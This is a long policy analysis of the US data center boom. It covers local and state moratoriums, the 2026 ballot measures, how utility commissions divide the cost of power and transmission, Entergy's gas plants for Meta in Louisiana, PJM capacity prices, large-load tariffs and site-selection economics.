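People who hold this view first argue that cloud and AI companies are spending private money because they expect customers to pay for computing. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and $1.3 trillion of leases signed in the year to mid-October. Its authors write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. The leases are good evidence that companies expect demand to last, though the companies could be wrong.

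Another claim is that the grid was short of capacity before AI arrived. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, an essay for a free-market law and economics blog, Depp (2026) compares data centers to a heavy truck on a neglected bridge. Utilities had planned for flat demand, and PJM lost more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2023 and 2025 while new plants waited to connect. But Depp cites an estimate from the consulting firm E3 that supports only part of this claim. E3 attributes about half of a recent jump in PJM's capacity price (what suppliers earn for being available at peak demand) to growth in peak demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to plant retirements, market rules and other supply problems.

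Depp also argues that a moratorium, a temporary halt to applications or approvals, builds no generators or transformers. That is true, but supporters of moratoriums mostly want time to write rules. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* proposes that Congress stop new data centers until protections for the public are in place, and that states and towns be allowed to keep stricter rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a pause can work if officials use it to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring companies and residents together.

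Finally, opponents of bans say that when a community blocks a data center, the tax revenue goes elsewhere. Lincicome (2026), in *Data Centers Are Not the Problem. Bad Policy Is*, written at the libertarian Cato Institute, cites Loudoun County, Virginia. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimates that a typical homeowner there would pay about $5,800 more in property tax each year if the county had to replace its data center revenue. The estimate assumes that the county would keep its spending the same.

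Projects blocked in one place could also move abroad. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, warns in *Speed to Power* (Loris) that restrictions could end the United States' lead over China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to build faster, but with conditions.

If a blocked data center opens in the next county, the town that refused it loses revenue, but the country loses little except time. The national loss is large only if the project is cancelled, moves abroad or is delayed by years. One town's ban is unlikely to cause that, but bans in most of the places with land and power might.

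### Disagreement over tax breaks

Lincicome wants states to end every data center subsidy. Virginia's sales tax exemption alone cost more than $1 billion in 2024, and Lincicome thinks companies would build without such help. On this view, the subsidies also give opponents a legitimate grievance, perhaps their only one. Costello (2026), a regulatory economist, agrees in *The Data Center Paradox*. Costello regards tax breaks as corporate welfare and most local opposition as a mistake, and thinks both harm society.

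The National Taxpayers Union disagrees. Its president, Pete Sepp, writes in the foreword to *Speed to Power* that states should extend their existing sales tax exemptions for business purchases to data centers. The usual reasoning is that the tax should fall on what consumers buy, and that taxing a company's equipment as well taxes the same product twice.

Depp would repeal any exemption that a neutral tax system could not justify. Under that test, a state that already exempts factory machines could also exempt servers, because doing so treats data centers like other businesses, but a state that exempts only servers favors one industry.

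### Who comes to the hearing

People normally use Olson's logic to explain how a few companies get their way at the public's expense, but opponents of obstruction apply it to a project's neighbors. Suppose a data center would bring a county of 100,000 households $100 million in tax revenue over its life, or $1,000 per household, but would lower the value of 300 nearby homes by $50,000 each, or $15 million in total. The county as a whole would gain, but few people will give up an evening to attend a hearing for $1,000 that they might receive over 20 years. The owners of the 300 homes will attend, and officials may hear from almost nobody else.

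Costello argues that an active minority can defeat a more passive majority at town meetings and even in referendums. Depp adds that many people who would benefit from a project, such as future workers and suppliers, don't yet know it would affect them.

However, a crowded hearing doesn't show that the opponents are wrong. If 3,000 homes were affected instead of 300, the losses would be $150 million and the county should refuse, but the hearing would look much the same. The other side can also be organized, since the developer has more at stake than any household and can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting.

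Neighbors mainly reply that they live with harms that distant users of AI never see. Backup generators and on-site gas plants pollute the air nearby, and cooling equipment can make noise day and night. At the Digital Gateway, a 22-million-square-foot complex planned for Prince William County, Virginia, opponents objected to large buildings beside a national battlefield and to new substations and transmission lines. Costello concedes that a town can lose more than it gains even when the country benefits. In that case, residents who vote no understand their own interests.

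A developer could in principle offer the town enough in taxes, quieter equipment or direct compensation to make it better off, but residents would need to know what is coming. Depp acknowledges that secrecy has deepened distrust of data centers. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, also written for SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) report that Amazon Web Services and Google have begun to drop nondisclosure agreements.

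Opponents of obstruction also disagree about who should decide. Lincicome thinks almost all local opposition is mistaken but accepts it as an exercise of local control. Costello would consider moving decisions to a state or federal body, though only as a last resort. This might not help developers much, since states also halted projects in 2026.

### Local and state moratoriums

Nobody has a definitive count of local moratoriums. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) puts the number at more than 300 in late October, while KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same month. The counts differ even more over shorter periods. Davis and Olson's data show 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, published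 by the cooling equipment maker Iceotope, lists at least 42 bans from early June to late July, though its author calls the list a working one rather than a census. All the sources report that the number rose sharply in 2026.

Most of these measures are temporary. Memphis, where xAI has one of its largest AI clusters, rejected an 18-month pause on a tied vote and then adopted a 135-day one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to the end of June 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted a pause in November although it had no applications for a very large data center, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

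Towns also use moratoriums against power plants. In April, Michael Bommarito's inventory, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), listed 222 local moratoriums on data centers, solar and wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. Of these, 148 were in force and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. This supports the broader complaint about obstruction, since a region that blocks both the data center and the solar farm does nothing to relieve its shortage of electricity.

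Three states have gone further:

| State | What the state paused in 2026 | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Certain environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, from July 14 | After one year |
| Texas | Grid connections pending an audit, from August 3, and state environmental permits, from September 21 | None set |
| Oregon | Use of state land, then air and water-discharge permits from October 9 | July 1, 2027 |

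New York's statewide moratorium was the first, according to *Pausing Progress?*, an article in Engineering Inc., a trade magazine for engineering firms. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to the law firm McGuireWoods in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

### Polls and the November 2026 elections

A Quinnipiac poll in July found that 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. Loris cites a Politico poll more favorable to the industry, in which 37 percent of voters would support a data center within three miles of their home, 28 percent would oppose it, and 28 percent were neutral. Sepp thinks opposition fades as people learn more about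 data centers, but there is little sign of this in the later state polls and the election results.

Voters in 13 states faced at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, according to a tally by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia that Greenwood cites. They had decided 47 by November 4, choosing tighter control in 46. Forty-one measures were on the ballot on November 3, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would rule out any large AI training site, and five others banned all data centers. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

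Data centers were also an issue in races for higher office. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico had promised to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The candidates won on many issues, so their victories are weaker evidence of voters' views on data centers than the ballot measures are. Still, Barkin and colleagues found that of 20 major-party nominees for governor in states with large planned buildouts, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions on new projects, with a roughly even split in both parties.

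These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a vocal minority is overruling a majority that favors data centers. A few dozen people can dominate a local hearing, but not easily a general election with a Senate race on the same ballot. Opponents were presumably most successful at forcing votes where they expected to win, so 46 out of 47 overstates national hostility. The Ohio and Pennsylvania polls avoid this bias because they covered whole states.

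A different version of the argument holds even if the local majority is real, because most of the people who benefit from AI live elsewhere and have no vote. The Pennsylvania poll asked respondents about a data center in their own community, and people can oppose one there and still want someone else to host it. If every town reasons this way, the country builds too few data centers, even though each town acts sensibly.

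### Whether blocked projects moved or died

Developers have abandoned some data center projects at their proposed sites. Prince William County rezoned land for the Digital Gateway in 2023, but Virginia's Court of Appeals voided the rezonings in a dispute over public notice. One of the two developers, QTS, ended the project in July 2026 and withdrew its appeal, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). The same month, another developer withdrew its request to rezone 186 acres in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Developer withdraws rezoning request for controversial data center in Hoffman Estates*. In metro Atlanta, the owner of one proposed site now plans housing there instead, according to WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026).

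Other refusals had less effect. Palm Beach County, Florida, refused to let a project expand into a large AI data center, but construction at the site continued under approvals from 2016, according to Lopez (2026) in *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*.

It is hard to tell whether a canceled project has moved. Developers often pursue several sites at once, so an apparent replacement may be a project they would have built anyway. The national pipeline is a better guide to the total effect. SemiAnalysis checked planned projects one by one and found about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoriums, of which only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to be late. Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's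 *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

This is strong evidence that local moratoriums had not stopped the buildout by October. It is weaker evidence about their eventual effect, because an audit of planned projects leaves out any that developers never proposed. The audit also left out the Texas permit freeze, which Barkin and colleagues consider the biggest risk to their forecast. They expect the United States to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, nearly 30 percent of it in Texas. Most of the 2028 projects have not started construction.

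Outgoing Texas Governor Greg Abbott could lift the freeze after the state's grid operator finishes its audit, due on December 10, and another agency completes a review of water use. The freeze would last about eight months if approvals instead wait for the legislature's session, which runs from January to the end of May, and almost a year if they wait for new laws to take effect. Texas could therefore delay far more computing capacity than hundreds of towns have so far.

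### Private grids for data centers

Several of these writers would take data centers off the public grid. Lincicome, Loris and their colleagues promote "consumer-regulated electricity," under which a private company builds power plants and lines for customers who sign contracts with it. The system has no physical connection to the public grid, and in return neither the state utility commission nor FERC regulates its prices or investments. Supporters argue that other ratepayers cannot end up paying for a plant outside their system, and that developers need not wait for a grid connection.

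In most states, utility law makes this difficult or impossible. New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that exempts off-grid providers from regulation as public utilities. Utah's option for customers of 100 megawatts or more is a related but narrower reform. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a bill to exempt fully off-grid systems from federal electricity regulation.

One objection to a private system is that it can't draw power from other systems when a turbine fails, so its owner must pay for spare generators, as the IEA's estimate for on-site gas power assumes. It also competes with public utilities for scarce turbines and fuel, which can raise other customers' costs even though the systems aren't connected. Nor does it help pay the public grid's fixed costs, which Loris claims is an advantage of having large customers such as data centers on the grid. If the private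 owner later runs into trouble and asks to connect, regulators will face the planning problem they were supposed to avoid.

Data centers that generate their own power can still face local opposition. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data center development in New Mexico, was to run on its own gas-fired microgrids, and opponents have objected to air pollution and water use. Davis and Olson report that local opposition, permitting and power supply problems have delayed it. In Texas, the freeze on environmental permits also covers on-site power.

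## Who pays for the power that data centers use

Private grids appeal to people who fear that other ratepayers will pay for data centers. When a data center buys power from a utility, who pays depends mostly on how the state's utility commission divides the utility's costs among its customers.

### How a commission divides the bill

After setting a utility's revenue requirement in a rate case, the commission divides it among customer classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial. The guiding rule is cost causation, under which each class should pay roughly what the utility spends to serve it.

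*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by consultants at E3, describes the usual steps for dividing a utility's costs among classes of customers. Analysts sort the costs by function, such as power plants, transmission lines and local wires. They then determine whether each cost is driven by the energy customers use over the year, their demand at the busiest times, or the number of customers. Each class gets a share of the cost in proportion to its share of the driver. The commission turns the result into a tariff for each class, with the same prices and terms for every customer in it.

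The choice of driver can greatly change how much each group of customers pays. Suppose that households use 40 percent of a utility's energy but account for 55 percent of demand in the peak hour, because they run their air conditioners on the same hot afternoon. If transmission costs $100 million a year, households owe $40 million when the commission allocates the cost by energy use and $55 million when it uses peak demand. Experts can defend either method as consistent with cost causation. Martin and Peskoe add that courts seldom overturn a commission's choice.

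Beer and colleagues define a cost shift as one group of customers paying more than the costs it causes, and so subsidizing another group. New demand can also raise everyone's price without any subsidy, if it makes power scarce. Much of the argument over data centers comes from confusing cost shifts with price increases.

### Special contracts

Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates and concluded that other customers were probably paying some of the cost of serving data centers. They had particular doubts about the special contracts that utilities negotiate with single customers. If the contract price is lower than the cost of service, the utility can ask in its next rate case to recover the shortfall through higher rates for everyone else.

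In the 40 proceedings on special contracts, commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis. Few outsiders took part. Olson would have predicted this, since a ratepayer who hired an expert to contest the confidential terms would have spent much more than they stood to save.

The best documentary evidence of a deliberate cost shift involves a customer that wasn't a data center. Duke Energy, one of the largest US utilities, offered a big customer a discount worth $325 million to keep it from switching to a more efficient power producer. Internal documents laid out a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other ratepayers. The documents became public only because the competitor sued Duke under antitrust law. The case shows that a utility had the motive to shift costs and was willing to act on it, but not how often utilities do the same for data centers.

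Beer and colleagues reply that confidential contracts still get scrutiny, because regulators can read the terms that the public can't. How much this scrutiny protects anyone depends on the state. Kentucky's commission limits discounts to five years, requires the price to exceed the utility's marginal cost, and has rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company. Kansas lets its regulators approve a special rate for the sake of jobs and tax revenue. Mississippi has removed its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

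### Transmission lines that everyone shares

FERC approves the formula that splits the cost of a regional transmission line among utilities. Each state commission then decides which customers pay their utility's share, and many of the formulas that states use are decades old.

In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of power plants and "unprecedented data center load growth," mostly in Virginia. It assigned about half of the cost to Virginia's utilities and about a tenth to Maryland's. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities collect an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs from households. At those shares, Maryland households would pay about $330 million toward the projects, plus the utilities' return.

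Some of that is fair, because a new line makes the grid more reliable and lets cheap power travel farther, and PJM assigns half of the cost according to a simulation of which utilities benefit. But the simulation doesn't show which of a utility's customers benefit. In Maryland, a state formula sets the household share on the assumption that customers benefit in proportion to the energy they use.

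Power lines built for a single customer are harder to defend as a shared expense. In 2024 Virginia's largest utility proposed a $23 million project for a new data center. Commission staff found that without the data center the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time." Under the tariff then in force, households would pay about half the cost.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calculated that ratepayers in seven of PJM's 13 states took on $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission needed to connect data centers, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a literature review from Columbia University. Utilities normally recover such sums over decades, and data centers are ratepayers too, so households will pay only part of the total and not all at once. This is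 still the most direct evidence of a large-scale cost shift, because utilities needed these lines for identifiable customers.

### Cutting demand for one hour a year

A data center can also lower its share of the cost of power lines after they are built. Large customers often pay demand charges based on how much power they draw during the hour when the system reaches its annual peak. Martin and Peskoe point out that a company that can predict that hour can draw less from the grid by running its own generators.

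Suppose a utility has a fixed transmission bill of $100 million a year and divides it among customers in proportion to their use in the peak hour. Households draw 800 megawatts in that hour and a data center draws 200.

| | Data center runs normally | Data center cuts to 50 MW at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Total peak demand | 1,000 MW | 850 MW |
| Household share | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 800 / 850 = 94.1% |
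| Households pay | $80 million | $94.1 million |
| Data center pays | $20 million | $5.9 million |

The data center has shifted $14.1 million a year in costs to households. If there are 400,000 households, each pays about $35 more a year, even though electricity use changed in only one hour of the year.

This result assumes that the bill is fixed. If the utility had known beforehand that the data center would cut back, it could have planned for a peak of 850 megawatts. If that had reduced the bill to $85 million, households would have paid 94.1 percent of it, or $80 million, the same as before. Flexible demand therefore saves money if planners can rely on it, but otherwise shifts costs. Martin and Peskoe recommend making flexibility a condition of service, and cite an estimate from Duke University researchers that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of data centers if utilities could curtail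 them for a few hours a year.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

Some developers prefer to connect directly to an existing power plant, especially a nuclear plant. Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants, has argued that a data center supplied this way doesn't use the utility's network and shouldn't pay for it. Exelon, a utility company that owns only wires, estimated that one such arrangement would shift $58 million to $140 million in delivery charges to other customers. Constellation called this a "phantom" cost shift.

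Constellation is right that customers don't lose money they never received. But a nuclear plant has to stay synchronized with the rest of the grid, and a data center next to it benefits from that. The fair charge is probably above zero but below Exelon's estimate, which assumes the data center would otherwise have become an ordinary customer paying full rates. FERC has since ordered PJM to write clearer rules for these arrangements.

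Direct deals between power plants and data centers also affect wholesale prices. Nuclear plants supplied 21 percent of the capacity in one recent PJM auction, and PJM's independent market monitor warned that prices would rise sharply if all of them made such deals. Most of this effect comes from the added demand itself, since a new data center that bought the same amount of power from the grid would also tighten the market.

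### Meta and Entergy in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, wants to build ten gas plants for Meta's data centers in Richland Parish, in rural northern Louisiana. In *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), IEEFA, a research group critical of the plan, puts the expected demand at about four times New Orleans's peak demand.

The state's Public Service Commission approved the first three plants on August 20, 2025. They have a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts and an original price of $3.2 billion. The customer was Laidley, then a Meta subsidiary, which signed a 15-year contract with options to extend it to 30. Laidley must pay minimum monthly charges, which Entergy set to cover the plants' yearly cost, and termination fees if it leaves early. It also pays directly for transmission improvements.

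These terms protect other customers fairly well for 15 years, but gas plants can last much longer. If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion will remain to be recovered when the first contract term ends. If Laidley leaves then, other customers will be left with the plants and the remaining cost. That might suit them if Louisiana needs the power, but otherwise they will be paying for idle equipment.

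The settlement had support well beyond the two companies. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) lists commission staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association as fellow signatories. Opponents argued that customers could still owe "hundreds of millions, if not billions of dollars," according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know*, but the calculations behind that estimate are confidential. The estimate comes from testimony by Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who also wrote IEEFA's report, so the estimate and the report are not independent assessments.

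Soon after the commission's vote, Meta sold 80 percent of the data center to Beignet, a venture created by the investment firm Blue Owl. Beignet was registered in Delaware on the day of the vote. It borrowed about $27 billion and now owns Laidley. Meta rents the site on four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. Susan Stevens Miller, an Earthjustice lawyer representing two opposition groups, argued in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026) that this arrangement had gutted the protections.

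Miller is more convincing about who guarantees the commitment than about how long it lasts. Laidley's contract with Entergy still runs for 15 years, whatever Meta does with its lease. But Laidley's promise is worth only as much as its assets and its guarantor, and by Miller's account the only signed guaranty came from Meta, which was no longer Laidley's parent. Meta also promised to make Beignet's investors whole if Meta left and a sale of the site fell short, but that promise protects bondholders and does not cover ratepayers. The commission declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

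In March 2026 Entergy applied to spend $21.37 billion on seven more gas plants and related equipment for a second data center, backed by a 20-year contract with another Meta subsidiary, Evest. WRKF's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026) reports that Davante Lewis, a commissioner who had opposed the first deal, estimated that ratepayers would still bear about a quarter of the risk. Lewis said the first deal had an offset, because Entergy would have had to replace aging plants anyway. The second deal has no such offset. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the plants for the first data center has gone over its original budget.

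Entergy also wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing 1,263-megawatt gas plant in Texas. Its cost, unlike that of the plants built for Meta, would go into ordinary customers' rates. In July, Walton (2026) reported in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* that one analyst thought the purchase was "increasingly in doubt."

Entergy's chief executive in the state, Phillip May, said that no single customer was driving the purchase, and cited a 2023 plan that already forecast a shortage from 2027. Lane Sisung, a consultant for the commission's staff, agreed that Entergy would need more power eventually, but testified that the size and timing of Meta's demand were "the principal drivers of the near-term shortfall." If so, other customers would be paying for a plant years before they needed it.

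On December 4, 2026, the parties filed a settlement under which Meta's side would absorb $331 million (Mckendry 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). Laidley would pay $238 million toward Westlake, a different plant that Entergy is building in Louisiana. That money would never enter the rate base, so Entergy could not earn a return on it from other customers. Evest would pay the remaining $93 million through its bills, because Cottonwood's seller would cut the price by $100 million and recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment at the second data center.

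Under the settlement, Entergy estimates that Cottonwood would cost a typical household $3.60 a month in the first year, down from $7.27 in the original proposal. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents a month once Westlake opens, which is projected for October 2030. The commission is due to vote on both Cottonwood and the seven new plants on December 16, but opponents have asked a court to stop it from using its fast-track procedure.

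### When new demand lowers prices

People who expect data centers to reduce other customers' bills start from the fact that much of a utility's cost is fixed. The average price is:

average price = total cost / electricity sold

A new customer increases both a utility's costs and its sales. The average price falls if the extra cost per kilowatt-hour is less than the old average, and rises if it is more. For example, a utility with costs of $1 billion and sales of 10 billion kilowatt-hours has an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center running steadily at about 230 megawatts adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours of sales. If the utility has spare capacity and can serve the data center for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average price falls to about 9.3 cents. If it has to build new plants and lines, and the cost is 13 cents, the average rises to 10.5 cents.

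| | Before | With spare capacity | With new construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Electricity sold | 10 billion kWh | 12 billion kWh | 12 billion kWh |
| Average price | 10 cents | 9.3 cents | 10.5 cents |
| Effect on other customers | | save $67 million a year | pay $50 million more a year |

The table assumes that everyone pays the average price. If the data center instead paid the full 13 cents, other customers would lose nothing.

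From 2019 to 2024, many states seem to have been closer to the case with spare capacity. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that states where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, or even price declines after inflation. They explain that utilities spent their grid budgets mostly on replacing old equipment, which they would have done anyway, and that growth in demand spread the cost over more sales. Beer and colleagues report that the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the same pattern in data through 2025, except in PJM.

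These comparisons don't prove that growth in demand lowered prices. California had some of the largest price increases while its demand shrank, but spending on wildfires alone added about 4 cents a kilowatt-hour there. Companies that use a lot of electricity also look for places where it is cheap, so low prices may have attracted the growth.

Studies of individual data centers come closer to measuring cause and effect. In a study that Amazon funded, E3 compared what Amazon's data centers paid in four utility territories with the extra cost of serving them. The average site paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. E3 projected a surplus of up to $6.1 million per 100 megawatts in 2030, but it looked at each site in isolation and did not model the main concern about 2030, which is how growth elsewhere would change supply and demand.

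E3 also studied Virginia, the world's largest data center market, for the state legislature and found no significant cost shift up to 2024. It warned that growth on the expected scale was unlikely to lower rates in the near term, and that customer classes could pay the wrong amounts while regulators caught up.

A working paper from the Georgia Institute of Technology found evidence that data centers raise local electricity prices. It compared counties before and after their first data center opened between 2010 and 2024. In counties that shared a utility with few others, where the effect is easier to detect, prices rose by about 5 percent overall and 3.6 percent for households. The paper cautions that data centers may have chosen counties that were already growing faster.

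Beer and colleagues conclude that no quantitative study has found evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their paper and reviewed it before publication, though they also report findings unfavorable to the industry. Their conclusion is compatible with the Georgia result, since a price can rise without a subsidy. It is harder to reconcile with the $4.3 billion in connection costs, which they treat as a flaw in how regulators allocate transmission costs. They also acknowledge that few studies exist and that many rely on correlation.

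The past is a poor guide here. In 2025 average residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Inflation-adjusted prices also rose in Virginia and Texas, where they had earlier fallen. Data centers were only one of many causes, along with storms, gas prices and aging equipment. But most new demand now requires new construction, and equipment costs more than it did. California's PG&E, whose grid runs at about 45 percent of capacity, may still be able to lower bills by adding customers, but a utility like Entergy that needs ten new plants for one customer can't lower them that way.

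### Capacity prices in PJM

In PJM, data centers have raised other people's costs even where they pay their full share. PJM sets capacity prices by auction, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price was $29 per megawatt-day for 2024, $329 for 2026 and a record $334 for 2027, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Capacity for a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would cost about $21 a year at the 2024 price and $244 at the 2027 price. Without a temporary cap that Pennsylvania's governor negotiated, the 2027 price would have reached nearly $530, or about $387 a year for the same household.

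E3 found that demand growth caused about half of the rise between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26. Data centers have probably become more important since then. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that PJM fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reserve target after raising its demand forecast by 5.2 gigawatts almost entirely because of data centers.

A small increase in demand for capacity can cost other customers a lot because every buyer pays the same price. Suppose other customers need 100 gigawatts of capacity, and 5 gigawatts of new data centers push the price from $100 to $150 per megawatt-day. The data centers pay their full share, $274 million a year, but everyone else pays an extra $1.8 billion a year. That extra money goes to the owners of power plants and is supposed to encourage them to build more. If new plants come quickly, the price falls again. If long waits for grid connections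 and turbines prevent that, customers keep paying the higher price without getting much new supply.

### Large-load tariffs and their limits

Commissions have responded with tariffs for very large customers. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, 30 of which took effect in the last two years. Many include a minimum bill, which charges the customer for most of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. Others set an exit fee, require a deposit or commit the customer for ten years or more.

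If a data center reserves 500 megawatts at $10,000 per megawatt a month, its full monthly bill is $5 million. If it uses only 200 megawatts, it would normally pay $2 million, leaving other customers to cover $3 million of fixed costs. An 80 percent minimum bill would raise its payment to $4 million and reduce the gap to $1 million.

Such terms matter most where growth is large compared with the existing system. Indiana Michigan Power expected data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 to 7,000 megawatts, and estimated that new plants could cost up to $17 billion. It proposed a 20-year commitment with a 90 percent minimum. Consumer advocates also wanted data centers to pay for all the plants built to serve them. Amazon objected that the utility's shareholders would earn a regulated profit while its customers took nearly all the risk. Both complaints have some merit, because the utility's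 proposal would have put the cost of a bad forecast on its customers, including data centers, rather than on its shareholders.

Tariffs solve only part of the problem. Most tariffs' terms end before the power plants retire. A minimum bill protects customers only if the company that owes it can pay, which is why the ownership of Laidley matters. A utility's tariff also can't protect customers of other utilities. When AEP, a utility in Ohio, proposed minimum payments for data centers, neighboring utilities protested that PJM would still charge them for part of any transmission line that AEP built for a data center that never opened. Tariffs don't undo the effect of new demand on capacity prices either. To address that, the Trump administration and 13 governors pressed PJM in January 2026 to have technology companies bid for 15-year contracts that would pay for new power plants.

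A separate rate class for data centers would at least make subsidies easier to see, and Oregon law now requires one. As long as data centers share a class with factories, regulators can't tell from a rate case whether the data centers cover their own costs.

Technology companies have also promised to pay their fair share, and some have signed the federal Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A pledge can make it politically easier for a commission to demand better terms, but the parties to a rate case still disagree about what a fair share is. Louisiana has gone slightly further by requiring companies that want its sales tax exemption to submit written commitments since October 2026, including one to protect existing customers from extra costs. Logan Burke, who directs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, says the exemption gives the state leverage but the state has no clear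 legal means to force a company to comply.

### Cost shift or capture

A policy counts as capture only if an industry pushed it away from the public interest. The transmission formulas probably shift costs to households, but they don't meet this definition. Regulators adopted them long before the AI boom, for lines that served everybody, and data center companies benefited without having to lobby. PJM's capacity prices don't qualify either. Mississippi's law is a better candidate because it removed a protection that other states keep, but proving capture would require evidence of who asked for the law.

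Louisiana has the most direct evidence of industry involvement. Two days before the 2025 vote on Meta's plants, Entergy vice president Larry Hand emailed Commissioner Foster Campbell a draft of the motion to approve them, according to WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026). The text in the commission's minutes matches the draft almost word for word, including a passage about Campbell's own career. For an earlier vote on a power line for a Hyundai steel mill, Hand had changed "maintaining affordable rates" to "ensuring cost-based, affordable rates." Daniel Tait of the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, thinks this change could help Entergy in court if customers later challenge who pays.

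The draft is good evidence of access to Campbell but weaker evidence of influence, and it probably didn't decide the Meta vote. Hand's email invited Campbell to revise the draft, commission staff had already signed the settlement, and Lewis says parties routinely send commissioners draft language.

The commission's treatment of information is more troubling. Entergy relies on Meta's figures for the data center's power demand and jobs, without independent verification. An administrative law judge ordered Meta to hand over the supporting records, but Meta objected that its methods were a trade secret. In August 2026 the commission sided with Meta by three votes to one, as McEwen (2026) reported in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*. The public therefore lost a means of checking the deal.

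Other facts count against capture. The fast-track procedure followed an executive order from Governor Jeff Landry, which fits the view that politicians act first, although WBHM found no clear record of who wrote the rule. Landry also ordered protections for ratepayers in June 2026, and the commission's own consultant gave the testimony that most weakened Entergy's case for Cottonwood. Meta then agreed to pay, which would not have happened if the industry fully controlled the regulator.

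Louisiana's ratepayers have taken on risk, but it is less clear so far that they have taken on costs. They may lose little if Meta stays for 30 years and its payments cover the cost of the plants. Whether the commission accepted too much risk on their behalf depends on Meta's demand forecasts and the charges in its contracts, both of which remain largely secret.

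## Whether subsidies and energy rules change where compute is built

Louisiana offers data center companies a sales tax exemption and a utility that will build power plants for them. If the power alone would have brought them, the state is giving up tax revenue for nothing. Whether the tax exemption affects their choice depends on what they value most in a site, and the best recent estimate is that they value speed most.

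### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries: Finland, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). For each country, they added up 12 years of income from renting out Nvidia's GB200 chips, subtracted costs and taxes, and added an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. They discounted future money by about 6 percent a year after inflation, because investors value money less the longer they wait for it.

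The US site came out at roughly $10 billion. They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the US site | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Power prices double | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
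| Turbine prices double (sites with on-site power) | $168 million |

Power prices matter less than one might expect because electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the base case. Chips and other computing equipment cost far more, and their prices are similar everywhere.

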